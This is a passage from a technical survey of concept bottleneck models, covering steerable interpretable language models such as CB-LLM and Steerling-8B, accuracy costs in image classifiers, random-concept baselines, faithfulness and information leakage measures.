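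| Measure | SST2 | Yelp | AG News | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering success expected by chance | 50% | 50% | 25% | 7% |
| Steering success without adversarial training | 57% | 69% | 52% | 21% |
| Steering success with adversarial training | 82% | 95% | 85% | 76% |
| Perplexity of CB-LLM's text | 116 | 13 | 18 | 38 |
| Perplexity of ordinary fine-tuned Llama 3's text | 85 | 7 | 13 | 42 |

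Without adversarial training, steering worked about twice as often as chance on AG News and three times as often on DBpedia, though Sun and colleagues describe it as close to random. Adversarial training still made a large difference on all four datasets. It may not remove the topic completely from the unnamed layer, which could encode it in a nonlinear form that a linear classifier can't detect.

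The loss of fluency is harder to judge. Sun and colleagues consider the perplexities similar, because text that isn't fluent can reach about 500. But on Yelp the perplexity roughly doubled, and in a version based on Llama 2 13B it rose from 31 to 79 on film reviews. The human ratings cover only the classifier, not how the generated text reads. Steering succeeded 86% to 93% of the time in the 13B version and 62% to 85% of the time in a version based on Mistral 7B.

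Sun and colleagues also trained a chatbot with four named units. Two detect whether the user's message is benign or harmful, and two make the reply benign or toxic. The chatbot classified 99.96% of test messages correctly, and its replies matched the chosen setting 91% of the time. Anyone who can edit the units can therefore make the chatbot toxic as easily as they can make it safe.

Image generators used a similar layout before language models did. In *Concept Bottleneck Generative Models*, Ismail, Adebayo and colleagues (2024) placed an unnamed channel next to the named concepts. According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, they discouraged overlap by pushing the named and unnamed vectors towards right angles. Steering through a named unit was in some cases ten times as effective as the methods they compared it with.

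Ismail, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) then applied the idea to proteins in *Concept Bottleneck Language Models for Protein Design*, with models ranging from 24 million to 3 billion parameters. Changing a named unit altered the intended property of the generated proteins about three times as much as other methods did. Proteins are a favourable case because the vocabulary is mainly 20 amino acids and software can calculate many properties directly from the sequence.

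### Steerling-8B

Ismail and Adebayo also co-founded Guide Labs, a company that trains language models around named concepts from the start. In February 2026 it released the weights of Steerling-8B, a diffusion language model with about 8 billion parameters. As a diffusion model, it learns to fill in masked tokens rather than only to predict the next one. The figures in this part come from the company.

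The training set was too large to label by hand, so Guide Labs built Atlas, an annotation system that extracted hundreds of millions of free-form tags from millions of documents and merged them into over 33,000 concepts. A model trained on these concepts then labelled more than a trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and academic prose. Steerling-8B was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens, including 150 billion in a later stage with more code and mathematics.

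Atlas labels chunks of text, not single tokens. Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025), in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, explain how the model learns token-level scores from these labels. If p_t is the predicted probability that a concept is present at token t, the probability that it appears somewhere in the chunk is

P = 1 − Π (1 − p_t)

where Π multiplies over the tokens. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 give P = 0.78, and training pushes P towards the chunk's label. But 100 tokens with a probability of only 0.02 each give P = 0.87. The model can therefore get a "medical" label mostly right without working out which words are medical.

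An ordinary language model computes a hidden state h for each position and multiplies it by a vector of output weights for each token to get that token's logit. Guide Labs inserts a concept module between the two steps. The module computes an activation a_i for each concept, multiplies it by the concept's learned vector v_i and adds up the results. Because everything after the activations is linear, concept i contributes exactly

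a_i (v_i · w_j)

to the logit of token j, where w_j holds that token's output weights. If "medical" has an activation of 0.9 and v_i · w_j is 2 for the token "dose", the concept adds 1.8 to that logit. Setting the activation to 0 removes exactly 1.8.

About 33,000 of the concepts have names and labels. About 100,000 more are "discovered" concepts, which the model learns without labels. In the December 2025 design, the sum of the named and discovered parts replaced h completely, and training pushed the discovered part to match what the true named concepts left out. A separate penalty reduced the correlation between the two parts.

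The released model adds a residual. According to *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026), it combines the named and discovered parts, removes them from the hidden state to get the residual, then adds them back. This divides the hidden state into named, discovered and residual parts, and training determines how much ends up in each. Taken literally, these steps return the original hidden state whenever nobody edits a concept, so unlike a plain bottleneck, the module doesn't restrict the information that reaches the output.

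Steerling-8B's benchmark scores are respectable for the compute used to train it. Guide Labs' release post, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports that the model's average over seven benchmarks is higher than those of LLaMA2-7B and Deepseek-7B, two 2023 models trained with more compute. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* puts it within about 10% of the average performance of open models of similar size trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. These differences in compute make it hard to tell from the benchmarks how much the concepts reduce performance.

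The company's scaling experiments are a better test, because they compare models with and without the module across three orders of magnitude of compute, using both diffusion and next-token models. The module imposed a small penalty that didn't grow with scale. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* also reports that larger models detected concepts more accurately and relied less on the residual. In the December post, concept detection had stayed flat across the three model sizes compared.

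In June 2026, Guide Labs launched Clarity, a platform that runs a version of Steerling-8B trained to follow instructions. Plant and Guo (2026) describe it in *Introducing Clarity* as a research preview available by invitation.

### Testing the steering

*The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) compares how well several kinds of interpretable model respond to steering. The test suppresses or activates a whole group of related concepts and measures the probability of the tokens associated with that group. Steerling had the sharpest contrast between the two conditions, with suppression bringing the probability close to zero and activation raising it to about the level of a concept bottleneck model.

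However, the test changed only the concept activations in the other models, whereas in Steerling it added concept vectors to early layers of the network, so many later layers could respond to them. The result is good evidence that the concept vectors can steer the model, but weaker evidence that the activations a user sees in the concept module control the output.

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to correct real mistakes. They tested Steerling-8B on 400 short medical cases, 144 of which involved a hazard such as a drug interaction or a heart emergency. The model detected 51 of the hazards. For the 132 hazards in physician-written cases, they then changed the 20 concepts most associated with each type of hazard.

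The best setting, which oddly suppressed the hazard concepts, corrected 17 of the 85 missed hazards but made the model miss 25 of the 47 it had detected. Suppressing randomly chosen concepts corrected 26 and made the model miss 29, and the difference between suppressing hazard concepts and suppressing random ones was not statistically significant.

Steerling-8B could barely do the task even without steering, so this result is weaker evidence against concept steering than it looks. The model flagged 35% of the hazardous cases and 31% of the harmless ones. If two runs each detected 47 of the 132 hazards independently, the second would catch about 30 that the first missed and miss about 30 that the first caught. The random suppressions came close to those numbers. The weights Guide Labs had released were also for a base model that had not been trained to follow instructions. Basu and colleagues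 call the concept library medical, although Atlas built it from general text and code.

They had more success with Qwen 2.5 7B, an ordinary language model. They steered it along an unnamed direction, computed from the difference between detected and missed hazards. At high strength, this corrected 19 of 79 misses and lost only 4 of 65 detections. This shows that steering can work without named concepts, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using them, because Qwen was better at the task to begin with.

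A forum post about *Steerling-8B* raises the more basic objection that training activations to match concept labels could make a model look interpretable even if the concepts don't cause its decisions. The linear formula answers this objection for the last step, because changing an activation changes the logits by a known amount. The objection is stronger for the layers before the module. They may already have selected the word "dose", in which case the "medical" activation would describe that selection rather than explain it.

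### How much of a token the named concepts explain

Guide Labs reports that over 84% of the contribution to token predictions on held-out text comes from the concept module. That figure includes the discovered concepts, which outnumber the named ones by about three to one, so it doesn't determine how much comes from named concepts. For example, if a token's logit is 5.0, with 1.4 from named concepts, 2.8 from discovered concepts and 0.8 from the residual, the module's share is 84% but the named concepts' share is only 28%. The actual share from named concepts could be much higher or lower than in this example.

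The concept module's share of a logit can also fail to show why the model chose a word, because the choice depends on differences between logits. Suppose the module adds 4.2 to the logits for both "doctor" and "nurse", while the residual adds 0.8 for "doctor" and 0.3 for "nurse". The module supplies 84% of the logit for "doctor", but only the residual makes "doctor" more likely than "nurse".

Removing the residual is a more direct test. Guide Labs says in its release post that this had only a small effect on several benchmarks. But even if scores didn't drop at all, that would show only that the named and discovered concepts together are enough.

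For CB-LLM, Sun and colleagues measured concept detection, steering and fluency, none of which measures how much of each token's logit comes from the named units. CB-LLM has between two and 14 named units, so most of the information needed to choose a particular word has to come from the unnamed layer.

The largest of these text generators is a 13-billion-parameter CB-LLM with this short list of concepts. The evidence for lists of tens of thousands of concepts comes from models with at most 8 billion parameters. Guide Labs calculates that its concept module, which makes up 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters, would make up less than 1% of a frontier model's. The estimate doesn't cover how much of such a model's predictions would pass through the named concepts, which is still unknown.

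## Measuring what the bottleneck costs in accuracy

A researcher can measure how much task accuracy an image classifier loses with a concept layer by training one model with the layer and one without, then comparing the two. Many papers report this difference, but often the two models differ in other ways too.

### A fair comparison

The largest distortion comes from the backbone, the pretrained network that supplies the image features. In *Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model*, Du, Dou and colleagues (2025) tested the label-free method on CIFAR-100 with two backbones. Its accuracy was 64.6% with a ResNet-50 and 82.0% with ViT-L/14, a larger network. Switching to the larger backbone raised accuracy by 17 points, while the concept layer lowered it by only five or six points with either backbone.

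A new method can therefore seem to have eliminated the accuracy loss when it has only used better features. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) report 92.5% accuracy on CIFAR-100, against 86.8% for LaBo and 65.1% for the label-free method. But they chose the best backbone for each dataset and copied the older figures from the original papers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of their method.

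A fair test compares the concept bottleneck model with an unrestricted linear head, a single layer that predicts the class directly from the backbone's features. Both should use the same frozen backbone and training images. A paper should also state how many concepts each class score uses, because accuracy usually rises with that number. The bottleneck model must predict the class from the concept scores alone. Saralajew and colleagues check this by subtracting the accuracy of a linear probe on the concept scores from the model's accuracy. A positive difference suggests that the model also uses other information.

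### The reported gaps

The table below gives the accuracy of a linear head minus that of the bottleneck model, in percentage points. Du and colleagues supply the ResNet-50 figures, except those for VLG-CBM, and the ViT-L/14 figures for the post-hoc and label-free methods. Their own model, FCBM, uses a small network to turn each concept's text vector into class weights, so a developer can replace the concept list with little or no retraining. The ViT-L/14 figures for LaBo and PCBM-ReD come from *Concepts from Representations*, and PCBM-ReD is that paper's own method. The ViT-B/32 figures come from *Concept Flow Models* (Wang and Paschke, 2026). Its model arranges the classes in a tree and uses a different set of concepts at each branching.

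| Method | Backbone | Concepts per class | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CUB | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc | ResNet-50 | 32 | 12.1 | 14.0 | 12.6 | 11.8 |
| Label-free | ResNet-50 | 27 | 2.4 | 5.6 | 14.1 | 7.1 |
| FCBM | ResNet-50 | 29 | 3.0 | 5.4 | 7.5 | 6.8 |
| VLG-CBM | ResNet-50 | 5 | about 0 | about 4 | about 11 | about 13 |
| Post-hoc | ViT-L/14 | 33 | 5.9 | 12.7 | 17.0 | 18.3 |
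| Label-free | ViT-L/14 | 28 | 0.8 | 5.0 | 9.8 | 4.4 |
| LaBo | ViT-L/14 | not limited | 0.4 | 1.4 | 2.6 | −0.1 |
| PCBM-ReD | ViT-L/14 | not stated | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.3 | −0.6 |
| LaBo | ViT-B/32 | 58 to 358 | 3.7 | 6.6 | 6.6 | – |
| Concept Flow | ViT-B/32 | 7 to 109 | 3.0 | 5.2 | 6.0 | – |

The VLG-CBM row is approximate because Srivastava and colleagues don't report a linear head, so we compare against Du and colleagues' head on what appears to be the same CLIP backbone. The negative values show that a bottleneck model can be more accurate than the linear head, since differences in training can outweigh a small loss in accuracy from the bottleneck.

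LaBo loses 1.4 points of accuracy on CIFAR-100 in one paper and 6.6 in the other. Wang and Paschke used a smaller backbone and allowed only two concepts per class, or 200 in total, so neither figure applies to LaBo in general.

PCBM-ReD's accuracy gaps are tiny because its classifier receives an approximate copy of CLIP's image vector. A closer copy makes the gap smaller, whether or not the concept phrases describe the image.

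Two other recent methods aim for high accuracy with few concepts. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports 34.6% accuracy on ImageNet with ten concepts, more than twice that of its label-free baseline. In *AnyBottle*, Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026) start with an unrestricted classifier and a pool of unnamed directions from a sparse autoencoder. Their program repeatedly adds the direction that best accounts for the remaining difference between the bottleneck's output and the classifier's. On six image and two text datasets, the resulting model's accuracy is close to the unrestricted classifier's, and it uses about a tenth as many concepts as earlier methods that need no concept labels. The program names the directions only after selecting them, so this accuracy is not evidence that the names are right.

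### What causes the gap

An incomplete concept set limits accuracy even when a model predicts every concept correctly, as in Marcou and colleagues' animal task with nine concepts. Wang and Paschke isolated a similar effect on UCF101, a dataset of human actions. A linear head scored 94.5%, and their tree without a concept layer scored 93.7%. Adding a layer of 202 concepts lowered the tree's accuracy to 85.4%, so the limited concept list caused nearly all of the drop from the linear head's score.

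A weak concept encoder can lower accuracy even when the true concept values would allow good predictions, as in Marcou and colleagues' bird task. When a model supplies the concept labels, its quality also matters. Tapli and colleagues compared classifiers built on the same ResNet backbone, using ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The linear head scored 91.3%. A bottleneck trained to reproduce the concept scores of SigLIP, a vision-language model, scored 90.1%, while one trained to reproduce those of a different model, SAIL, scored 85.6%.

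The label predictor f also contributes to the accuracy loss, since a linear f can't learn rules such as XOR. Making f sparse lowers accuracy further. On ImageNet with ViT-L/14, Du and colleagues' ordinary linear head scored 84.1%, but a sparse head with about 29 features per class scored 73.0%. The label-free bottleneck, with a similar number of concepts per class, scored 79.7%. Sparsity may therefore account for much of the gap between the bottleneck and the ordinary head, and concept scores worked better than raw features as inputs to a sparse layer.

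Tapli and colleagues narrow the gap with distillation, training f to match the linear head's output as well as the correct labels. With a ResNet-50 and SAIL's concept scores, this raised accuracy on ImageNet100 from 82.3% to 85.5%, closing about a third of the gap to the linear head. On the scene dataset Places365, accuracy rose from 33.6% to 35.4%, still far below the linear head's 47.3%. They leave open whether the distilled f relies on the concepts' meaning or on other information in the scores.

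### Why meaningless concepts can work

In many recent models, both the concept layer and f are linear. If h is the feature vector, W_c the weights of the concept layer and W_f the weights of f, the model computes

W_f (W_c h) = (W_f W_c) h

The product W_f W_c is a single matrix, so the two layers together are just a linear classifier on the features. Tapli and colleagues call this the linearity problem.

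Take an image with only two features, h = (3, 1), and a linear head with weights (1, −1), which outputs 3 − 1 = 2. Now pick two arbitrary directions, (1, 2) and (2, −1), and name them "fifth" and "handle". The image's scores are

fifth: 1 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 5

handle: 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5

If f gives these scores weights of −0.2 and 0.6, it outputs −1 + 3 = 2, the same as the linear head. The two outputs match for every image, because −0.2 × (1, 2) + 0.6 × (2, −1) = (1, −1).

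In two dimensions, one score restricts h to a line. A second score in a different direction gives another line, and the two lines cross only at h. Similarly, scores along d random directions almost always determine a vector of d features.

With fewer directions, f can still approximate the original classifier. Srivastava and colleagues prove that with k random concepts, the expected squared error of the best linear f is at most

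λ_max (1 − k/d) ‖w‖² for k < d, and zero for k ≥ d

w holds the original classifier's weights, and λ_max is the largest variance of the features in any direction. For 512 features, 256 random concepts halve the bound, and 512 random concepts reduce it to zero.

Real feature vectors usually vary in far fewer than d independent ways. Schmalwasser and colleagues show that if the vectors lie in an m-dimensional subspace, their scores along m random directions are enough to recover them exactly. Their argument also covers scores passed through a reversible function such as tanh, but not scores rounded to 0 or 1, because rounding can't be undone.

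A small number of random directions also roughly preserves the distances between images. If the feature vectors of two images differ by u, a random direction v with standard normal entries gives them scores that differ by v · u. The average value of (v · u)² is the squared distance ‖u‖². An estimate from a single direction can be far off, but the average over k directions has a typical relative error of √(2/k), or 10% for 200 directions. Images far apart in feature space therefore stay far apart in the list of random scores. The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma makes this precise for a finite set of points. Schmalwasser and colleagues use a version for curved surfaces, in which the number of directions needed grows in proportion to m but only logarithmically with d.

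### Experiments with random concepts

Tapli and colleagues used random strings such as "yeoxs" as the concepts in a linear bottleneck, and then words from a Wikipedia article on Roman law. Both versions reached over 85% accuracy on ImageNet100.

Schmalwasser and colleagues froze a layer of random directions and trained only f. As they added directions, accuracy approached that of the unrestricted classifier on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, CUB and the synthetic dataset Elements. Post-hoc models with meaningful concept lists did only marginally better than models with the same number of random directions. A linear decoder also reconstructed the original features better as the number of directions grew, as the geometry predicts.

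Real concepts have a larger advantage over random phrases when the classes are hard to tell apart. In Wang and Paschke's experiments, 60 LaBo concepts gave 90.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and 60 random dictionary phrases gave 89.2%. On CUB, with 400 concepts, the figures were 65.1% and 52.2%. A developer who reports only the accuracy with real concepts doesn't show how much of it comes from their meaning.

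To address the linearity problem, Tapli and colleagues put a nonlinear function (ReLU) between two layers of the concept encoder, so that the whole model no longer reduces to one matrix. This made accuracy depend more on the concept list: replacing the real concepts with random strings now lowered accuracy on ImageNet100 by roughly 25 points. But even with these meaningless names, the model still reached about 60% accuracy on a task with 100 classes.

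They also propose a test of the concept list before training. For each image, the program takes the 100 highest concept scores, converts them into shares that add up to 1, and computes the entropy, −Σ p ln p. Low entropy means that a few concepts stand out. On ImageNet100, the average entropy was 3.66 for relevant concepts and 4.50 for Roman law concepts, the same as if the shares were spread evenly over 39 and 90 concepts. On CUB, the difference was much smaller, with 4.31 for the dataset's own attributes and 4.49 for Roman law concepts. The test can catch an unsuitable list, but it doesn't check whether the concepts that stand out are present in the image.

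### Accuracy at a fixed number of concepts

Srivastava and colleagues' answer to random concepts is to limit how many each class can use. They define the number of effective concepts (NEC) as the average number of nonzero weights per class in f. Here is an invented f with three classes and four concepts:

| Class | Red head | Blue back | Rosy breast | Long bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woodpecker | 0.8 | 0 | −0.3 | 0 |
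| Kingfisher | 0 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Crow | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |

The classes have two, three and one nonzero weights, so the NEC is 6/3 = 2. To reach a chosen NEC, Srivastava and colleagues start with a strong sparsity penalty, relax it until f has about the right number of weights, and then remove the smallest ones. They recommend reporting accuracy at an NEC of 5, since a person can easily inspect five concepts. These are their results in per cent with a CLIP ResNet-50:

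| Concept layer | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CUB | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 67.6 | 29.5 | 25.4 | 18.0 |
| Label-free | 84.1 | 56.5 | 31.4 | 52.9 |
| LaBo | 78.7 | 44.8 | 42.0 | 24.3 |
| VLG-CBM | 88.6 | 65.7 | 60.4 | 59.7 |

With the limit, random concepts do much worse than VLG-CBM's. The limit also makes short explanations more accurate. When Srivastava and colleagues kept only the five largest weights per class in models trained without a limit, 49% of the label-free model's answers on CUB changed, as did 81% of LaBo's. A user who saw only the top five concepts would have missed much of what determined those answers.

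The remedy doesn't always work. With a ResNet-18 backbone on CUB, random concepts reached 68.9% at an NEC of 5, well above the label-free model's 53.5% and not far below VLG-CBM's 75.8%. This is probably because the ResNet-18 commonly used for CUB has already learned to separate the 200 species, so even a random direction carries a lot of information about them. Accuracy at a fixed NEC is therefore hard to interpret without the random baseline for the same backbone.

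NEC also counts the concepts behind one class score, while a decision compares several class scores. In the toy example, choosing between woodpecker and kingfisher involves all four concepts. Limiting the number of concept scores also doesn't restrict what information each one carries. VLG-CBM's training labels depend partly on the class, so its concept scores can help identify a species without reflecting what is visible in the photo.

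### Measuring the concepts themselves

Schmalwasser and colleagues conclude that researchers have to examine the concept layer separately from f. They call a concept layer faithful if it predicts the true concepts as well as possible on the actual task images. On Elements, where the true concepts are known, they used three measures: concept accuracy, the cosine similarity between each learned direction and the one learned from true labels on the task images, and task accuracy with an f that applies the correct rule.

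The first source of unfaithful concepts is a difference between the images used to learn the concepts and the task images. Each task image in Elements shows one object. The table compares concepts learned from different kinds of images.

| Images used to learn a concept | Direction similarity | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy, trained f | Task accuracy, correct f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task images | 0.96 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
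| Several objects, all with the concept | 0.97 | 70% | 100% | 99% |
| Several objects, at least one with it | 0.57 | 89% | 100% | 85% |
| Very different pictures | 0.47 | 77% | 100% | 21% |

The trained f has perfect accuracy in every row, so its accuracy can't be used to tell good concepts from bad ones. Concept accuracy can also mislead. In the second row it is only 70%, but the directions are nearly right and the correct f works. The concept layer probably ranks the images correctly but puts the cut-off between "present" and "absent" in the wrong place.

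When the task images have no concept labels, a developer can estimate the damage from a bound:

task error ≤ error on the borrowed images + d̂/2 + a term for limited data

d̂ measures how different the two sets of images are. Its value is 2(1 − 2ε), where ε is the error rate of a classifier trained to tell them apart. If the classifier only guesses, ε is 0.5 and d̂ is 0. If it errs 5% of the time, d̂ is 1.8 and the bound rises by 0.9, which is too much to guarantee anything useful. The measure works better for ranking sources of concept images. On CUB, with concepts borrowed from the image collection Broden, its correlation with the actual loss of concept accuracy was above 0.85. The bound as given also assumes that a concept means the same thing in both sets.

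The second source is systematic error in machine-made labels, such as reporting a boat wherever there is water. Schmalwasser and colleagues detect it by measuring the size of the label errors and their correlation with each of the network's features. On the first 50 CUB concepts, the errors of CLIP, DINOv3 and Grounding DINO all correlated significantly with the features. Randomly flipping 40% of the labels produced no more significant correlations than would be expected by chance.

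This second measure requires true labels for at least a sample of images, and by itself it ranks labelling models poorly. On Elements, the average correlation was lowest for Grounding DINO (0.142), followed by CLIP (0.152) and DINOv3 (0.155). Schmalwasser and colleagues call Grounding DINO preferable by this criterion. But with the correct f, DINOv3's labels gave the best task accuracy and Grounding DINO's gave the worst.

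### Equally accurate models with different concepts

Even when the concepts are accurate, task accuracy doesn't determine which of them a model relies on. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models*, looked for bottleneck models that perform almost equally well but use different concepts. "Rashomon set" usually means all the models whose loss is within a small tolerance of a good reference model's. In this paper, the tolerance corresponds to about 1.5 percentage points each of task and concept accuracy.

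They trained ten models together on one frozen backbone, each with its own small set of added weights. The loss penalised the worst task and concept errors among the ten, as well as similarity between the models' concept predictions. They then listed the ten most influential concepts in each model and counted the distinct concepts across the lists. This count could range from 10, if the lists were identical, to 100, if they had no overlap.

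| Training | Animals (AwA2) | CIFAR-10 | Birds (CUB) | Skin lesions (HAM10000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different random seeds | 43 | 36 | 51 | 36 |
| Feng and colleagues' method | 59 | 61 | 63 | 57 |

The first row matters most for ordinary users because the models were not trained to differ. Retraining a bird model with only the random seeds changed produced models whose top-ten lists together covered 51 concepts.

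In one example, a model recognised beavers mainly by what they lack, such as stripes and the ability to fly. Another model relied partly on the beaver's small size and chewing teeth. Both predicted the concepts and the animal correctly. Six yes-or-no concepts could in principle distinguish AwA2's 50 animals, so a much longer concept list is highly redundant and gives a model many ways to reach the same answer.

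The choice among equally accurate models can matter in practice. Feng and colleagues compared ten models that predicted wavy hair in celebrity photos with similar accuracy. They measured how often each model detected the trait in wavy-haired people who were young and in those who were not, and the difference between the two rates ranged from 0.1 to 5.9 percentage points. A developer who has several such models can avoid one that depends on a suspect concept, such as "jungle" for deer. A developer who trains only one can learn from its weights how that model separates the classes, but another equally accurate model might give a different explanation.

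## Detecting leakage

Concept accuracy depends only on the rounded scores, but the label predictor f usually receives the unrounded ones. A concept's scores can therefore round to the correct value every time and still carry information that the concept doesn't contain.

### A correct score that identifies the class

Suppose a task has four equally common classes, and the model has a single concept, which is present in A and B only. The model gives every image of a class the same score:

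| Class | True concept | Score | Rounded score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.95 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |

Leakage can occur even when concept accuracy is 100%. Suppose there are four equally common classes, so identifying the class Y takes 2 bits of information. The true concept narrows the choice to two classes, so the mutual information I(concept;Y) is 1 bit. The model's concept score differs for each class, so I(score;Y) is 2 bits, and the extra bit is leakage.

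Even a linear f can use that bit. Let s be the score, and let f pick the class with the highest total:

A: 3s − 1.5

B: 2s − 0.65

C: s − 0.15

D: 0

For s = 0.75, the totals are 0.75, 0.85, 0.60 and 0, so the answer is B. The formulas also give the right answer for the other three scores, so the model is always right, although a model given only the true concept value could be right at most half the time. A user would probably read 0.75 as moderate confidence that the concept is present. If she knows that it is present and raises the score to 1, the answer changes from B to A, which is wrong.

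Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues distinguish two forms of leakage in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*. Write c_i for the true value of concept i and ĉ_i for its score. In concept-to-task leakage, the score has more information about the answer than the true concept has:

I(ĉ_i; Y) > I(c_i; Y)

In leakage between concepts, two scores have more information about each other than the two true concepts have:

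I(ĉ_i; ĉ_j) > I(c_i; c_j)

The second form appears if we add a concept that is present in A and C, with a score of 0.9 for those classes and 0.1 for the others. Knowing whether one concept is present leaves the other at 50-50, so the true concepts share no information. But the first concept's score determines the second's, so the scores share 1 bit.

Parisini and colleagues give the example of a tumour's grade (how aggressive it looks under a microscope) and its stage (how far the cancer has spread). The two are correlated, but doctors define and assess them separately. If a model's grade score also reflects the stage, a doctor who reads it as grade alone could make a bad decision. The overlap may help the model, because when one score is wrong, another can supply the same information.

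### Leakage without joint training

Leakage is easy to explain under joint training, because any concept score that helps predict the answer lowers the task loss. Mahinpei and colleagues tested whether leakage would stop if the concept predictor g never learned from the answers.

One experiment trained a model to classify handwritten digits as odd or even. The two concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5", but every 4 and 5 was removed from the data, so both concepts were absent from every image. The concept predictor g was trained on the concepts alone and then fixed, and the label predictor f was trained on g's probabilities. The true concept values would have allowed only 50% accuracy, but the model reached 69%.

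Their explanation is that a soft score depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not a 4", and some digits lie closer to that boundary than others. The "is a 4" score had a correlation of −0.72 with the main direction in which the images varied, and that direction alone predicted whether a digit was odd or even with 86% accuracy.

In a second experiment, each example had two features and belonged to one of three concepts, which partly predicted a yes-or-no answer. A network given the true concepts was right 74.5% of the time. Sequential training produced a model that was right 95.9% of the time, even though its g picked the correct concept for only 87.0% of examples. This g had mostly passed the two features through with a mild distortion, so a developer might wrongly conclude from the model's accuracy that the concepts nearly determine the answer. Putting a sigmoid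 on g's outputs distorted the features more and lowered accuracy to 89.5%, so the amount of leakage depended on a choice unrelated to the concepts.

Leakage can also make up for a missing concept. In the task with three random numbers, where the model has to tell whether at least two are positive, Mahinpei and colleagues also trained a joint model with only two labelled concepts and no spare unit. The signs of two numbers determine the answer half of the time and leave even odds otherwise, so the true concepts allow 75% accuracy (the paper puts the limit at about 83%, which is too high), but the model exceeded 90%. Each of its two scores predicted the sign of the third number with an AUC of about 0.75, whereas a score without leakage would have had 0.5. Even with all three concepts labelled, each score predicted the other two concepts with an AUC of about 0.65, and the label predictor f made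 the first concept look more important than it is.

### Rounding the scores

If the extra information is in the decimals, rounding should remove it. That worked in *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), which used synthetic data whose concepts had no information about the answer. Soft scores still gave high accuracy, and rounding them to hard scores lowered it to about 50%.

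Mahinpei and colleagues are less confident in this remedy because of an experiment with meaningless concepts. They cut the space of pixel values with random planes and used the side an image fell on as a concept. The task was again to tell odd digits from even ones, using the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7.

| Random concepts | Accuracy, hard values | Accuracy, soft scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
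| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

Soft scores always did better, and their lead grew with the number of concepts. But hard values also did far better than chance, which Mahinpei and colleagues take as a sign that leakage may occur with any kind of score. The accuracy with hard values needn't involve leakage, by the inequalities above. Knowing which side of a random plane an input is actually on gives some information about the digit, and knowing this for a hundred planes gives a lot. Rounding can stop a correct score from adding information, but it doesn't make an arbitrary list of concepts meaningful.

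Parisini and colleagues treat independently trained models with hard scores as free of leakage by definition. This is a sensible reference point as long as the rounded scores are correct. If g wrongly predicts "red head" for every bird of one species, those mistakes help identify the species even after rounding.

### Two leakage scores

Parisini and colleagues turn the two inequalities into scores. In the form that Moreau and colleagues use, the concepts-task leakage of concept i is

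CTL_i = max(0, [I(ĉ_i; Y) − I(c_i; Y)] / H(Y))

and the interconcept leakage of concepts i and j is

ICL_ij = max(0, [I(ĉ_i; ĉ_j) − I(c_i; c_j)] / √(H(ĉ_i) H(ĉ_j)))

H is entropy, the number of bits needed to remove all uncertainty about a variable. In the four-class example, H(Y) is 2 bits, so CTL is (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. The first score has an entropy of 2 bits and the second has an entropy of 1 bit, so ICL is (1 − 0)/√2 = 0.71.

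To compute the leakage scores, a researcher runs the model on images with known concepts and classes. For the true concept values, the researcher can estimate the mutual information by counting how often each concept occurs with each class. Counting doesn't work for soft scores, because exact values rarely repeat, so Parisini and colleagues use the KSG estimator, a nearest-neighbour method, with three neighbours. Roughly, if the images whose scores are closest to a given image's score nearly always share its class, the score contains a lot of information about the class.

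Concept accuracy can't replace this calculation. Parisini and colleagues trained three models on a small task with two concepts. One used hard scores, and the others used joint training with λ = 1 and λ = 0.01. The hard model and the λ = 1 model had essentially the same concept accuracy and F1 score. But in the λ = 1 model, the first concept's scores also varied with the second concept and with the answer. At λ = 0.01, the distribution of these scores looked more like the answer's than the concept's.

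To test the two measures, Parisini and colleagues compared them with an intervention score:

accuracy of an f trained on true concepts − accuracy of the model's own f when given the true concepts

If f has learned to depend on leaked information, it does worse when the true values replace the scores, so the difference is positive. CTL and ICL were good predictors of how models differed on this measure, and better than earlier leakage measures. Concept-to-task leakage was usually the more important of the two.

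However, the intervention score can miss leakage. In the four-class example, the model's f answers A when the concept is 1 and D when it is 0, so it is right half the time. An f trained on the true concept is also right half the time, so the intervention score is zero even though the model leaks a full bit. Parisini and colleagues regard poor performance after corrections as certain evidence of leakage, but they acknowledge that good performance doesn't rule it out. The agreement between the measures is therefore good evidence that CTL and ICL detect the leakage that harms performance after corrections, but weaker evidence that they detect other leakage.

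Parisini and colleagues identify four main causes:

- The concept representation has too much capacity, as when g passes on logits or vectors.
- The concept set is incomplete.
- The form of f doesn't suit the task, as when a linear f has to compute XOR.
- The concept labels have too little influence on training, as with a small λ.

Concept embedding models have the first problem by design. The 2025 preprint reports severe leakage in these models in every setting tried. The 2026 journal version uses them as a case study and reports leakage between concepts as well as the concept-to-task leakage that their design makes possible. The intervention score isn't a useful check for these models, because a concept's vector still comes from the image after the concept is corrected and can still carry leaked information.

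### Other measures and their blind spots

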